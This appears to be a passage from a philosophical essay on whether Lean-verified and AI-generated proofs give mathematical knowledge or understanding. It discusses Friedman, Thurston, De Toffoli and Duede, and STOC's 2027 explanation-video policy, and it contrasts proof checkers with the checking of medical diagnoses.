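The case therefore does not decide between reliabilism and the modest demand. The two differ over a believer who has no such reasons, like the doctor who trusts a good system out of habit. Another such believer would be a student who has never heard of Lean and believes the theorem because she sees "Your solution is okay!" on a screen in Rubinstein's laboratory.

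Some mathematicians and philosophers think even the number theorist is missing something. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. To illustrate the understanding he wants, he borrows the example of someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and sees why there can be at most two.

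This is a high standard for knowledge. Mathematicians often use theorems from other fields without studying the proofs, and by Friedman's standard they do not know those theorems. During the debate over the four-color proof, Swart (1980) proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. The Riemann hypothesis hardly belongs in that category, since few published proofs have been checked so thoroughly.

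De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a traditional proof gives readers reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because they can in principle go through it themselves. They also write that proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. If that were still true, people would not yet be justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with Duede and Davey's earlier argument that a transparent checker gives knowledge. The essay is more convincing about what else mathematicians want from a proof, such as ideas they can share and reuse.

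William Thurston had made this point in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy over the four-color theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. For Thurston, the purpose of the work was to help people understand mathematics. That understanding may take a long time, as two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

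If understanding is the aim, mathematicians may need to reward it directly. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) writes that proofs have served as a proxy for understanding but no longer guarantee it now that machines can generate them. He proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit once given to new proofs. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for similar reasons. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work.

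A video seems a sensible test, because people often discover that they do not understand something when they try to explain it, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zippers and flush toilets. However, an author could still read out a script that an AI system had written. The rule also requires only the people who present a result to understand it, so everyone else may believe it without understanding it.

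### Why nobody can check a diagnosis this way

Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could provide scientific knowledge outside mathematics. In medicine, the main obstacle is that new information can overturn a good argument. A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later, but the doctor's case for sarcoidosis might be excellent until the patient mentions that she used to machine beryllium. A program can't reject a diagnosis for omitting a fact that nobody asked about in the way that Lean's kernel rejects a proof for omitting a step.

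A biopsy is perhaps the nearest thing to a proof checker for this patient. If it finds the typical clumps of cells, the case for sarcoidosis is much stronger, whether a neural network or a medical student first suggested the disease. But the lung disease that beryllium causes produces the same clumps, so doctors can't distinguish the two diseases from the biopsy. Taking lung tissue also carries risks, while running a proof through another checker takes only computer time.

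Programs can check parts of a medical answer, such as whether every finding in an explanation appears in the patient's record, or whether a dose is within the limit for the patient's weight. Such a check justifies belief only in the part it covers, just as Lean code for a corollary does not establish the main theorem. When Ruth was choosing between two cancer drugs, a program could have proved that drug B had the lower expected loss given her ratings of the side effects, but not that numb fingers would be as bad for her as she thought.
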